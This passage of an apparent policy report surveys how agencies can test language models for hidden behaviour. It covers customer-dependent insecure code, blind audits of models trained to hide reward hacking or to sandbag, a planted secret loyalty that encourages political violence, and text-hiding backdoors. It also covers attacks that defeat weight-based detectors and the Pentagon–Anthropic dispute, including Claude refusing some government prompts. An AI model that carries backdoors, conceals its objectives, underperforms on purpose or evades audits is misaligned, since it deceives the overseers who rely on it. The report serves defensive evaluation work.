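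Eren and colleagues then shuffled each task's results among the identities 1,000 times, which removes any real link between identity and code, and measured the spread that remained. For country, the typical ratio of the real spread to the shuffled spread was 1.00, so the apparent differences between countries were mostly noise. They had looked large because there were fewer programs for each country. Occupation had a small effect beyond what shuffling produced. Gender seemed to have one too, but neutral changes of wording produced about as much variation, so the wording may have been the cause.

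CrowdStrike could apply the same method to its existing data by shuffling the customer labels within each task and counting how often the shuffled data contain a gap as wide as Tibet's. It would need to run new tests to check whether rewording the prompt changes the result. If the model is reacting to Tibet, "for a company in Tibet" and "for a Tibetan company" should have the same effect.

*When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) examined the security of code from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Google's Gemini 2.5 and found no systematic pattern across descriptions of the user. For GPT-OSS-120B, a scanner raised 48 warnings on code from the neutral prompt and between 34 and 71 for the other descriptions. The highest count is 48 percent above the neutral one, a difference with a p-value of about 0.035 if each description received about the same number of requests. Reporting only that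 comparison would give a result much like CrowdStrike's, even though GPT-OSS-120B had no Chinese political training.

### Backdoor or side effect

None of the three companies has shown that a developer meant its model to write weaker code. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to do so. Booz Allen staff said in a webinar published with the company's *There are major risks with allowing Chinese LLMs to code* that they were not asserting any nefarious reason. Hirundo's study cannot establish whether anyone put the gap there on purpose, according to its appendix, although Luria writes of "early evidence of backdoors".

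CrowdStrike suggests the cause may instead be a side effect of political training. If DeepSeek followed China's content rules by training R1 to treat Falun Gong or Uyghur activism as bad, the model may have learned to behave badly in other ways when those names appear, including in the code it writes. This would be a case of emergent misalignment, in which narrow training leads to broad misbehaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) supports part of this explanation by showing that training can tie bad behaviour to a context as a side effect. After training on data that included insecure code, models such as DeepSeek-V3.1 seemed normal in standard tests but gave misaligned answers when their instructions mentioned coding.

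Heim favours a similar explanation. He told Fox News that Booz Allen's study seemed credible, but called it "pretty implausible" that Chinese developers had built in sleeper agents with these triggers. He blamed broader training to follow the party's positions, and expected the difference in security to be small in practice. Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and researcher at King's College London, was more sceptical, seeing too little evidence for Booz Allen's causal claims or for extending them to Chinese models as a class.

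R1's behaviour also fits poorly with sabotage, because a saboteur would want programs that work and look sound. A model that refuses nearly half of Falun Gong's requests loses those chances to plant a flaw, and the refusals alert the customer that something is wrong. An account panel open to every visitor is easy to notice, and one of CrowdStrike's examples was not valid code.

The results for Qwen3-Coder are less clear, because a foreign intelligence service might well target a US defence contractor. But the attacker would gain little, since at Hirundo's rates 59 of every 100 apps would be exploitable anyway and naming the contractor would add 11 more. A careful saboteur might still keep the effect small so that it looks like noise, and the three studies can't rule this out.

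The political explanation also has gaps. If training to avoid sensitive subjects makes the code worse, the models that refuse most should show the largest rises in score. In Booz Allen's figures, MiniMax refused most often but its score rose by only 20 percent, while Qwen3-Coder refused less and its score rose by 130 percent. Four models are too few to settle the question. Booz Allen also described models that wrote 70 to 150 lines of reasoning about Chinese policy before writing worse code for a US agency, which suggests that this reasoning distracted them. But Booz Allen could read the reasoning of only DeepSeek, Kimi and MiniMax, not that of Qwen3-Coder, whose score changed by far the most.

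Some of the effect may not be political. Claude, an American model, also scored 18 percent lower under the US government label. Booz Allen's staff said that Claude wrote more code for the federal agency, and they guessed that it was trying to meet government security standards. A model with different training data might associate the same label with older systems or more complicated programs, and so make more mistakes. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to test several American and European models with the same set of labels, including both Chinese and American government customers.

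Olejnik also objected that the prompts were unnatural, because a real government employee would be unlikely to tell a model they work for the FBI. Booz Allen's staff replied that developers, especially at start-ups, often mention who will use their software. Heim pointed out that nobody needs to type the customer's name. An agent working on existing code reads the files, and the licence notice at the top of a file often names the company or agency that owns the code. An agency could use a simple program to replace its name with a neutral one before the model reads the files and restore it afterwards. If it did this for a random half of its tasks, it could also compare the two halves as a paired-prompt test on its own work.

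## Black-box tests and how they fared in blind trials

The companies that tested released models for weak code started with a guess that the customer's name might affect the code. An agency without such a guess needs a test that can find behaviour its staff haven't thought of. Researchers have proposed several black-box tests for this, most of which try to get the model to describe behaviour it learned in training or to exhibit it during the test.

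Researchers usually try such tests on models they tampered with themselves, which makes it easy to overrate the tests' success. Someone who planted a loyalty to a politician will ask about politicians, but an agency with no particular suspicion may spend weeks asking about suppliers. A blind audit removes this advantage because one team plants the behaviour and another looks for it without knowing what it is.

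### The first blind audits

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the first blind audit of a model with a hidden objective. They trained the model to pursue reward hacking, which means getting high marks from the system that grades its answers without doing the task well, and to conceal that objective. Three of the four teams that investigated found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* reports that methods that read the model's internal activity could recover the objective, but direct questioning never worked under realistic conditions. These results are more encouraging for an agency that holds its model's files than for a customer who can only send requests.

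A later contest used models that were sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below their real ability on tests. Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access was not enough to identify them. Under the rules described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the testers could not learn how the other team had trained the models, work out which original models they came from, or compare scores between suspect models. For comparison, they had one small model that they knew to be harmless. These rules imitate the situation of an outside body that receives a single model it doesn't trust. An agency can also compare its model with earlier versions and with other developers' models, but it still has to decide which of those to trust.

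### Questions and prepared replies

The simplest test is to ask the model whom it serves and when. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their test models often admitted a hidden behaviour when asked. They then trained the models to give harmless answers to the questions that had produced admissions. Admissions became much rarer, even on questions left out of the training. A hostile developer can do the same, so a denial is weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour.

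A model's admission that it has a secret is also weak evidence, because language models readily make up secrets when a question implies that they have one. In the secret-loyalty study, an AI judge flagged 106 answers as revealing the planted loyalty, but the researchers read them and found that only 71 did.

Testers can also write the beginning of the model's reply and let the model continue, as Cohere did when it investigated the Qwen upload. If that beginning admits a loyalty, the most likely next words may name the principal. Testers can also have the model continue the start of some private notes, or a plain sentence about the model with no conversation around it.

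Another method is to have the model write the user's next message. A model can learn from both sides of its training conversations, but training it not to admit what it learned usually covers only its own replies. The user messages it writes may therefore resemble the ones in its hidden training data.

### Automated auditing agents

An auditing agent is a language model that tests another model. Petri, which Anthropic published in 2025, takes short descriptions of situations, such as an opportunity for sabotage, and develops each into a conversation with the suspect model. Another model then scores the transcript for worrying behaviour.

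Sheshadri and colleagues measured how much different tools help an agent of this kind. They chose 14 hidden behaviours to plant in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, including a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions and a habit of inventing citations about AI safety. For each behaviour they made four versions of the model, 56 in all, by combining two ways of planting the behaviour with two ways of training the model not to admit it. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

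| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries of Petri's conversations | 30.9% |
| Prepared replies, user messages or plain text, tried one at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prepared replies, tried in bulk | 51.6% |
| User messages written by the suspect model, in bulk | 53.2% |
| Plain text for the model to continue, in bulk | 58.0% |

The bulk tools used a helper model to write many varied openings, ran them all and gave the agent the results. Agents used the same methods poorly when they had to supply the openings themselves. In two thirds of the runs where plain-text continuation was available, the agent never tried it.

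Petri's summaries often misled the agents that read them. Petri's standard situations mostly concern dramatic sabotage, and these agents spent many of their questions on themes such as self-preservation. They did better than agents limited to chat at detecting models that agreed with users' mistakes, succeeding in 41 of 64 runs compared with 17. But they found a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 for the chat-only agents.

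The average rates probably overstate how well the tools would work against an attacker, who would choose the version that is hardest to audit. The hardest models had learned the behaviour from example conversations and had been trained not to admit it, using the stronger of the two methods. Agents succeeded on these models only 22.2 percent of the time on average, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. However, agents stronger than Haiku 4.5 now exist and might use the same tools better.

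These rates also don't measure false alarms, since every model in the benchmark had something to find. An agency that audited an honest model this way would still receive ten suspicions and have to check them all.

One of the 14 behaviours closely resembles a trigger based on the customer's name. The model gave researchers from Anthropic only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. Agents limited to chat rarely noticed. When an agent had the model write user messages in bulk, the imaginary users claimed to work for Anthropic, so the agent compared how the model treated people from different companies. On models given the weaker training against admitting their behaviour, the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. An agency could have its own model write thousands of user messages and count which organisations and countries appear in them unusually often.

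### A loyalty that the tests missed

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger tried black-box tests on a harder target. They trained three Qwen models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, to serve a particular politician. The models were meant to encourage violence or sabotage when a user showed extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help this politician, and to behave like ordinary assistants in all other conversations.

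The training worked about equally well at all three sizes. The models showed the loyalty in 70.0, 69.5 and 70.0 percent of new conversations that met the condition. They showed it in at most 2.5 percent of conversations where the user's views were not extreme, and in at most 1 percent where the extreme views favoured a different politician.

The researchers then tried five fixed techniques: direct questions, prepared replies, prepared private notes, plain text, and letting the model write the user's messages. They wrote ten prompts for each technique and ran each prompt three times. They repeated this at five levels of knowledge, which determined what the prompts could mention.

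| What the testers knew | Answers that revealed the loyalty, three models together | Highest rate for one technique on one model |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0 of 450 | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0 of 450 | 0% |
| The condition that activates this loyalty | 0 of 450 | 0% |
| The politician's name | 21 of 450 | 17% |
| The name and the condition | 52 of 450 | 33% |

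Knowing the condition did not help without the name. This makes sense because the loyalty is so narrow that an angry user who supports a different politician doesn't activate it.

The fixed techniques produced no false alarms on the three original Qwen models after the researchers had checked the flagged answers by hand, but Petri did. When given both the politician's name and the condition, Petri played angry supporters of the politician, and the trained models showed the loyalty in 40 to 50 percent of conversations. But the smallest original model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 percent. A weak model may go along with an extreme user whichever politician that user supports. When Petri was given less information, its scores did not reliably separate the trained models from the originals.

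Lamerton and Roger repeated the tests on the 7-billion-parameter model with four other politicians' names to distinguish loyalty from mere compliance. With the fixed techniques, the true principal's name produced a revealing answer in 18 percent of cases, compared with 4 to 8 percent for the other names. Each name had 50 answers, so this is a difference between 9 revealing answers and 2 to 4, which is a small margin on which to base an accusation.

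Running this comparison for every plausible principal and condition would take 200,000 conversations if there were 200 names, 50 conditions and 20 conversations for each pair. Lamerton and Roger consider such a search impractical. An agency can shorten the list by asking who could have influenced the model's training. This will put the developer and its government near the top, but it could miss a company that bribed one of the developer's employees.

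The study may exaggerate how hard a loyalty is to detect. The researchers wrote the prompts themselves, only simulated ignorance, and tried only ten prompts per technique. The behaviour was also fragile. When they mixed the training examples with much more harmless text, the models still showed the loyalty in 55.5 to 64.5 percent of suitable test conversations, but Petri triggered it in only 3 of 300. Some of these audits may have failed because the loyalty rarely appears in conversations unlike its training data, which would also make it less useful to an attacker.

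In another respect, the task was easier than the agency's, because encouragement of political violence is far easier to recognise than a slight bias towards one supplier.

Checking the training data worked better than questioning the model, but the agency has no training data to check. An AI monitor rated 100 conversations at a time. Even when only about 3 percent of the data was poisoned, one of the three conversations it rated most worrying was planted.

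### Feeding answers back to the model

Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, tested a method that requires no assumptions about the trigger. The tester sends an ordinary message, such as a request for a joke, then sends the model's answer back as a new message, without the earlier conversation. The tester does this with each new answer, up to ten times, and checks for malicious output. Hasan and Hossain call this self-feeding, and expected it to make the conversation drift towards the content of the model's most recent training.

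Researchers fine-tuned six open-weight models, with 3 to 15 billion parameters, on backdoors that covered 11 types of attack, such as stealing passwords and secret surveillance. They started 20 chains on each model, each with a different everyday message. The payload appeared in 23 of the 120 chains, or 19.2 percent. When they instead sent each message ten times, the payload appeared for only one of the 120 combinations of message and model, in which the message asked for help with lost login details.

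A tester needs only one successful chain per model, and five of the six models had at least one among their 20. The test missed the sixth because success rates varied widely between models. Ten chains succeeded on Qwen-3, one each on Llama-3.2 and Phi-4, and none on Gemma-3. If every chain had an independent 19.2 percent chance of success, 20 chains would produce at least one success 98.6 percent of the time. At a rate of one in 20, a tester would need 59 chains for a 95 percent chance of at least one success. Six models is also a small sample, and detecting five of them is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from 36 to over 99 percent.

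Hasan and Hossain report false alarms in 0.17 percent of the messages they sent to clean models. The rate per model matters more to someone deciding whether to reject a model, and the method flagged one of the six clean models. Both false alarms came from that model, Llama-3.2, which mentioned surveillance in harmless contexts. Cutting the chains to four steps would have removed both false alarms and still caught the same five models, but Hasan and Hossain found this in the same data, so it needs testing on new data.

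The main weakness is how crudely they built the test models. Backdoor examples made up 80 percent of the fine-tuning data, compared with the 1 to 3 percent that Hasan and Hossain consider realistic. The transcripts suggest that this high share made triggers easier to find. After a few steps the model tended to ask what the user needed, and when fed that question it replied as a typical user would. Because four fifths of the user messages in its fine-tuning data were triggers, the reply was often one too. With one trigger in 100 messages, the chains might seldom reach one. The payload was also a plain label naming the type of attack, which a keyword search could find. Self-feeding might still set off a backdoor that makes the model write insecure code, but the tester would see only a program that looked normal.

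### Checking the model's reasons

Suppose the agency's model sorts incoming reports into "urgent" and "routine" and gives a short reason for each decision. A hidden trigger in a report could make the model label that report "routine". If the attacker trained the model to change only the label, the reason may fit the report badly.

Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, turned this into a test. For each input they calculate

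drift = 1 − max(G₁, G₂),

where G₁ is the share of the reason's meaningful words that also occur in the input, and G₂ measures how closely the reason resembles the most similar clause of the input. They measure drift on 256 clean examples and set a limit that about 5 percent of those would exceed. Any later input above the limit goes to a person for review.

They tried this on two models with about 7 billion parameters, five sorting tasks and four types of backdoor. Without the check, the backdoors worked at least 98.7 percent of the time. With it, no more than 2 percent of attacks got through in 37 of the 40 combinations, but half got through in the worst case. The check flagged at most 3.7 percent of clean inputs.

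The test performed much worse when the attacker also trained the model to give reasons that fitted the input. Liu and Zou tried this on news articles with one of the models. Even with a stricter limit that flagged 10 percent of clean articles, 69 to 92 percent of attacks got through. A version that takes more computation asks the model to quote its evidence, then checks whether the quotations alone lead to the same label. It still let through 46 to 63 percent of attacks. A hostile developer who knows that customers read the reasons would probably also train the model to give fitting ones.

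An earlier method, Chain-of-Scrutiny, has the model reason step by step and checks whether the reasoning supports the answer. Hasan and Hossain cite detection rates of 79 to 95 percent for it, but also false-alarm rates of up to 60 percent on mathematical problems. When Liu and Zou adapted it to their tasks and limited false alarms to 5 percent, it missed at least 90 percent of attacks in 35 of their 40 combinations. The tasks differ, but a method allowed to flag more than half of clean inputs will also catch more attacks.

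If one report in 10,000 contained a trigger and the check flagged 3 percent of clean reports, staff would read about 300 harmless reports for each real attack. That workload may be acceptable for decisions with serious consequences. The check also depends on short answers that the input can justify, so it would help little with a forecast that draws on the model's general knowledge.

### Planting a fact and asking about it

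In *What the Model Cannot See*, Russinovich (2026) built a backdoor that makes a model ignore any text between certain marks. The model leaves the text out of summaries, answers questions as if it were absent and denies that it exists. The marks can look ordinary, like the tags programmers put around comments. One version made a model miss planted security flaws when reviewing code. An outsider could put the marks into a document or program the agency imports, or the attacker could choose marks the agency already uses.

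A tester who suspects a particular kind of mark can find this backdoor in minutes. The tester plants an invented fact (security specialists call this a canary) between the marks, asks the model about it, and repeats this with other facts. In Russinovich's trials, an honest model got all eight such questions right and a backdoored one got none right. Even if an honest model failed one question in ten, it would fail all eight only once in 100 million trials.

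A tester who did not already suspect the model could not tell from its outputs that anything was wrong. The hardened versions, in models with 4 to 120 billion parameters, behaved almost normally on unmarked documents, and their answers about marked documents contained no measurable trace of the hidden passages. Someone who read the original document could notice the omission, but agencies often use a model so that nobody has to read the original.

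The agency can list the marks in its own files and in the material it imports, such as comment tags, security labels and document headers. Testing 200 of them with eight questions each would take only 1,600 requests. It can test a code-reviewing model the same way, by planting known flaws in files that carry the agency's usual headers and counting how many the model reports. Both tests miss any mark that is not on the list.

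### What the model's files add

*The Trigger in the Haystack*, the Microsoft work on sleeper agents, describes a way to look for a trigger without knowing the trigger or the payload. The first step is to give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it write, under 510 settings for how it picks tokens. Models tend to memorise poisoned examples more exactly than clean ones, so some of the text repeats poisoned examples, including the trigger.

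*The Trigger in the Haystack* then has a program collect recurring fragments and put each one in front of ordinary prompts. A fragment is suspicious if it makes the output more predictable, changes the output greatly, and the model largely ignores it when processing the rest of the prompt. The search doesn't need the exact trigger, because parts of it often work too. In one very small model, a single token from the trigger set off the payload about half the time.

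Khilar reports that this method detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms. That is far better than any black-box test has done against an unknown trigger, but the method assumes that the model learned its backdoor from poisoned examples. A backdoor made by editing a few neurons might leave no examples for the model to repeat. The internal signals are also weaker when the payload is insecure code than when it is a fixed sentence, because the code has to suit the request.

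Khilar's own method, which named part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors, compares the suspect model with the original from which someone fine-tuned it. For each token k in the vocabulary, it calculates how strongly the changes act on that token. The raw figure σ(k) is almost useless, because harmless fine-tuning affects many of the same tokens. Khilar therefore fine-tunes at least five clean versions of the original and calculates

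z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k),

where μ(k) and s(k) are the average and the spread of the same measurement among the clean versions. The token with the highest z is the suspect.

Two attacks defeated the method without weakening the backdoor. In one, the attacker left the model's first 13 layers out of the training, then added random changes of a normal size to those layers to hide this. The method failed on all eight models treated this way. In the other, the attacker also trained the model to keep Khilar's own statistic low, and the method failed on both backdoors tested. In every model trained this way, the trigger still ranked first in some part of the network, but it no longer ranked first in the combined score.

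The 14 successes came from two models with well under a billion parameters. Khilar cites a US research programme's conclusion that analysis of weights "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures". The method also needs a trusted original model, so it can't help if the original developer is hostile.

An agency can also use white-box access to check individual answers during normal work. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a method that makes many small random changes to a model's parameters and records how each change affects the probability of the suspect answer and of answers to a set of trusted examples. These probabilities should rise and fall together if the same internal process produced all the answers, but the suspect answer's probability should vary more independently if a backdoor produced it.

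In tests on language models, a backdoored answer looked more anomalous than a clean one in at least 98 percent of pairs. This held even for models trained to disguise their internal activity. However, the trusted examples must not contain the trigger. If an agency took them all from its own records and the trigger was the agency's name, the backdoored behaviour would count as normal.

Training a backdoor to evade one white-box test can make it detectable by another. In the simpler versions of Russinovich's text-hiding backdoor, a probe of the model's internal activity identified the hidden content 57 to 79 percent of the time, compared with 2.5 percent by chance. Further training reduced the probe's accuracy to chance, but a different measurement then showed that the model drew far less on the marked text than any ordinary model does. Russinovich doesn't claim that every attacker faces this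 trade-off.

Access to the model's files doesn't guarantee a better audit. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent white-box tools, its average success rate rose from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the models that were easiest to audit, but fell by about four points on those trained more strongly not to admit their faults. One tool, which pushed the model's internal activity towards honesty, led models to admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent's overall success rate fell to 22.3 percent. None of the white-box tools matched the best black-box ones, possibly because their output was long and noisy and a small model had to interpret it.

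### Which test suits which threat

No trial has compared all these tests on the same models, so matching them to threats takes some judgement. Paired prompts remain the best choice for code that changes with the customer. They can also reveal slanted advice if the agency writes two versions of an invented case file about a supplier, changing only the supplier's name or country. Scanners and attacks on the running program are still needed to find flaws that appear whoever the customer is. None of the trials looked for information hidden in text that the agency publishes.

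| Threat | Test most likely to catch it | Knowledge it needs | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive code or commands after a fixed trigger | Microsoft's search for memorised triggers | The model's files, but nothing about the trigger | Backdoors that left no training examples to memorise |
| Weaker code for a certain customer | Paired prompts that change the customer's name | The detail to vary | Triggers that combine several details |
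| Slanted advice on a certain subject | Paired prompts with an invented case file | The subject of the slant | Slants that appear only in real cases |
| A secret loyalty | An auditing agent that acts out the situation, with other names as controls | The principal and the activating condition | Principals that nobody suspects |
| False facts | Comparison with a source that the model did not write | An independent record of the fact | Facts that nobody has recorded |
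| A trigger in an imported document that changes how the model sorts it | A check of the model's reasons against the document | A few hundred clean documents | Attackers who also train the reasons |
| Marks in imported text that make the model ignore it | Invented facts planted between the marks | The kind of mark | Marks that are not on the tester's list |
| A trait passed on to a second model through training data | Analysis of how the training changed the second model's parameters | A copy from before the training | Traits more complex than the simple preferences tested so far |

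## How governments, courts and independent experts judge the risk

No current test can rule out hidden behaviour in a model, so whoever approves a model for a closed network has to decide how much doubt to accept. Defenders of open-weight models argue that running them on the user's own machines removes most of the danger. Critics want suspect models kept out of sensitive work wherever they run. The US government's dispute with Anthropic raised a similar question about an American supplier.

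### The case for running a suspect model locally

In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department discusses Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The article supports restrictions on Chinese models but accepts the main arguments for hosting them locally. Customers can inspect and fine-tune an open-weight model and run it entirely on American hardware, in which case no data goes to China and nobody in Beijing can manipulate the service.

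Downloading a model protects an agency against later manipulation by the supplier, a benefit that is easy to underrate. A company that runs a model as an online service can replace it overnight or add a hidden instruction for one customer, who has no copy to examine. A downloaded file doesn't change, so earlier test results still apply to it, and whatever outside researchers discover about the public file is also true of the agency's copy.

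Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed officials' concerns and told Axios that "open-source models that are excellent should be used". Nvidia sells chips that run such models, so it gains when more organisations host their own models. An industry letter on open-weight models, dated July 27, 2026, does not mention China, as the Just Security author points out. A general defence of open weights doesn't show whether a particular developer has tampered with its model.

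Bans also have drawbacks. The author expects an outright ban to fail because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Without published evidence, a ban would look arbitrary to businesses and allied governments.

### The case for keeping it out

The same author thinks hosting the model locally is not enough, because its parameters still contain the Chinese government's positions and any tendency to write weaker code. The author also doubts that officials can separate critical uses from ordinary ones, since code written for a start-up may later end up with a defence contractor. An agency that refuses to install a suspect model could therefore still import software that the model wrote. The agency would have to check the code directly, because it often won't know which model wrote it.

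Booz Allen goes further and recommends that the US government and critical infrastructure ban any model that nobody can prove trustworthy. The ban would cover all four Chinese models it tested, including Kimi K2.5, whose score did not change with the US government label. The recommendation makes no exception for models that run locally. The company does not allege deliberate sabotage, and one of its staff compared the models to a builder who leaves no secret gate in a castle wall but uses "weaker mortar".

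Flaws in a model's output are a good reason to inspect that output or use another model, whatever the developer intended. But no current model could meet Booz Allen's standard of proof, so applying it evenly would exclude American models too. Booz Allen instead wants the government to help make "trusted American" models the global default, so in practice it relies heavily on a model's country of origin.

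### Rules for services and for downloaded files

The US government was still considering restrictions on Chinese models when the Just Security article appeared. The article suggests using a Commerce Department programme that could bar American firms from hosting these models or from sending traffic to online services in China. Only the ban on hosting would affect downloaded weights.

One possible precedent is the department's use of the programme in 2024 to prohibit antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. The department reasoned that Russian law compelled the company to cooperate with the intelligence services, and that the software had privileged access to its users' systems. The decision did not depend on how well the product worked. Only part of this reasoning applies to a model on a closed network. A government could compel a developer to tamper with training, but a model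 that only answers questions has no privileged access to anything. An agent that can run commands is closer to the Kaspersky case.

The other precedent is a January 2025 rule on internet-connected vehicles, which covers a whole category of technology from companies under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. The author would use test results to decide which models, developers and uses a similar rule should cover. The tests would check for political alignment, resistance to hijacking and backdoors, among other things. Political alignment is fairly easy to measure, but the blind trials showed that backdoors are much harder to detect, so a certificate that a model has none could give buyers false confidence.

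These standards would be voluntary at first, but the government could later write them into contracts, as it did with guidance on protecting sensitive information. For now, customers can't assume that an American host has checked a Chinese model. Microsoft states in its documentation that models it doesn't sell directly, including the open-weight Chinese ones, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", and it leaves the safety evaluation to the customer.

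One restriction already in force makes no exception for isolated networks, and it applies to an American company.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. The terms of use prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic allow all lawful uses. Anthropic refused, and in March he designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws. The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all of the department's systems and networks.

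Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down one in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On September 25, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

### Live access or training

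The Pentagon changed its account of how Anthropic might interfere with Claude. In a four-page memo in March, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also called Claude a black box that could contain hidden biases or backdoors. In a court declaration two weeks later, he again described a shutdown during an operation, but a week after that he discussed only the risk from new versions of the model. By the summer, government lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" update, and that live access was not the department's "true concern".

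Miller and Swift (2026) report in *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* that Anthropic responded to the fear of live interference by saying it has no access to Claude and no "kill switch" once the military has deployed it. Judge Lin found that the government had not rebutted this claim. The record before her also shows that Anthropic did have some kinds of influence over Claude Gov, the version for national security users.

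| Means of influence | What the California record shows | Effect of an air gap |
|---|---|---|
| Live commands or a shutdown | Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a deployed model | Blocks it |
| Monitoring of requests | The monitor scores requests for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot intervene | Keeps any such data inside |
| Training of the installed version | Anthropic trains the model to follow certain values | None |
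| A new version | Anthropic has to train a whole new model, which the Pentagon and cloud providers test before approving it | The customer decides when to install it, but its contents are already fixed |
| Terms of use | Anthropic cannot enforce them by technical means | None |

The influence the Pentagon ended up fearing therefore works through training, before the model is delivered. Ordinary software updates are often small patches, but each Claude update is a separately trained model. An air gap stops Anthropic from installing a new model remotely, but it doesn't ensure that the model is trustworthy.

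The D.C. Circuit majority took a similar view. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority replied to the argument about a kill switch that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

An agency with its own servers can reduce this problem by keeping the old version for a while and giving both versions the same tasks. Its staff could then investigate any differences, although most would be harmless. Refusing all updates would protect the agency from a poisoned new version, but its model would soon fall behind newer ones, and any backdoor in the old version would remain.

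### Two laws and two meanings of risk

The courts applied different laws. The law in the California case covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. Judge Lin read the law as aimed at covert acts and hacks. Anthropic had stated its conditions openly, and she found no reason to think it would turn to sabotage.

The law before the D.C. Circuit is broader, covering "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it so as to deny its function, among other harms. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by the technology trade association CCIA, explains that the majority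 took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something. This definition depended on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", so it did not require bad intent.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to CCIA, she read the same law as covering "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". In her view, the majority's definition would make any contractor a risk if it was willing and able to enforce limits the Pentagon considered unreasonable. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

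The majority's legal definition covers both open refusal and hidden sabotage, which are quite different problems for someone assessing a model. In the best-documented refusal in the California record, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the government to fix this, and nothing suggested malice. As with DeepSeek-R1, evidence of open refusals gives little reason to expect hidden sabotage.

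The two rulings don't directly contradict each other on the meaning of supply-chain risk. Bot Mutiny reports that the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. But the courts disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. Judge Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, in violation of the First Amendment, while the D.C. Circuit majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term.

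### The evidence behind the designation

Neither ruling relies on a test that found hidden behaviour in Claude. Judge Lin called the Pentagon's record "slim". It contained no explanation of how a backdoor would work, or why the department's own tests would fail to find one. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining argument was that it could not trust the company.

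The judges in Washington discussed the same difficulty at their hearing in May. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), Katsas suggested that even if the kill switch were set aside, the Pentagon would still worry that the model was unpredictable. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Both concerns are reasonable, but they apply to every large language model, so they aren't a reason to prefer one supplier to another. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, pointed instead to the prospect of "new red lines" and to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile posture" in the negotiations.

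Other government actions make it hard to believe that officials expected sabotage. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed the company that they were "very close" to a deal. Agencies later discussed using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, for sensitive work. The 180 days allowed for removing Claude are weaker evidence, because a delay that long makes little sense if officials feared Anthropic could switch the model off in wartime but is quite reasonable if they feared future versions.

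The Pentagon's tests may also look more reassuring in the California record than they are. Testers gave Claude realistic prompts and compared its answers with those of people and other models. Like other tests on ordinary prompts, this can reveal a common fault but will probably miss one that only a rare trigger sets off. The Pentagon could have made this argument in its record, although it would apply equally to Anthropic's competitors.

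The designation is therefore evidence that officials fear depending on a supplier that might later limit what its model will do. It is hardly evidence about whether Claude's parameters contain a backdoor, because the Pentagon's stated reasons would have been the same either way. The appeals ruling adds little on this point. The majority had to decide whether the Pentagon had legally sufficient support for its conclusion, with extra deference on national security, and did not have to estimate how likely sabotage was.

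Governments can also reject a supplier without making any such finding. Judge Lin noted that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI vendor and could have removed Claude through ordinary purchasing rules. An agency choosing a model for a closed network has the same freedom, and if two models do the work equally well, even a small suspicion about one is reason enough to choose the other.

### The request for a rehearing

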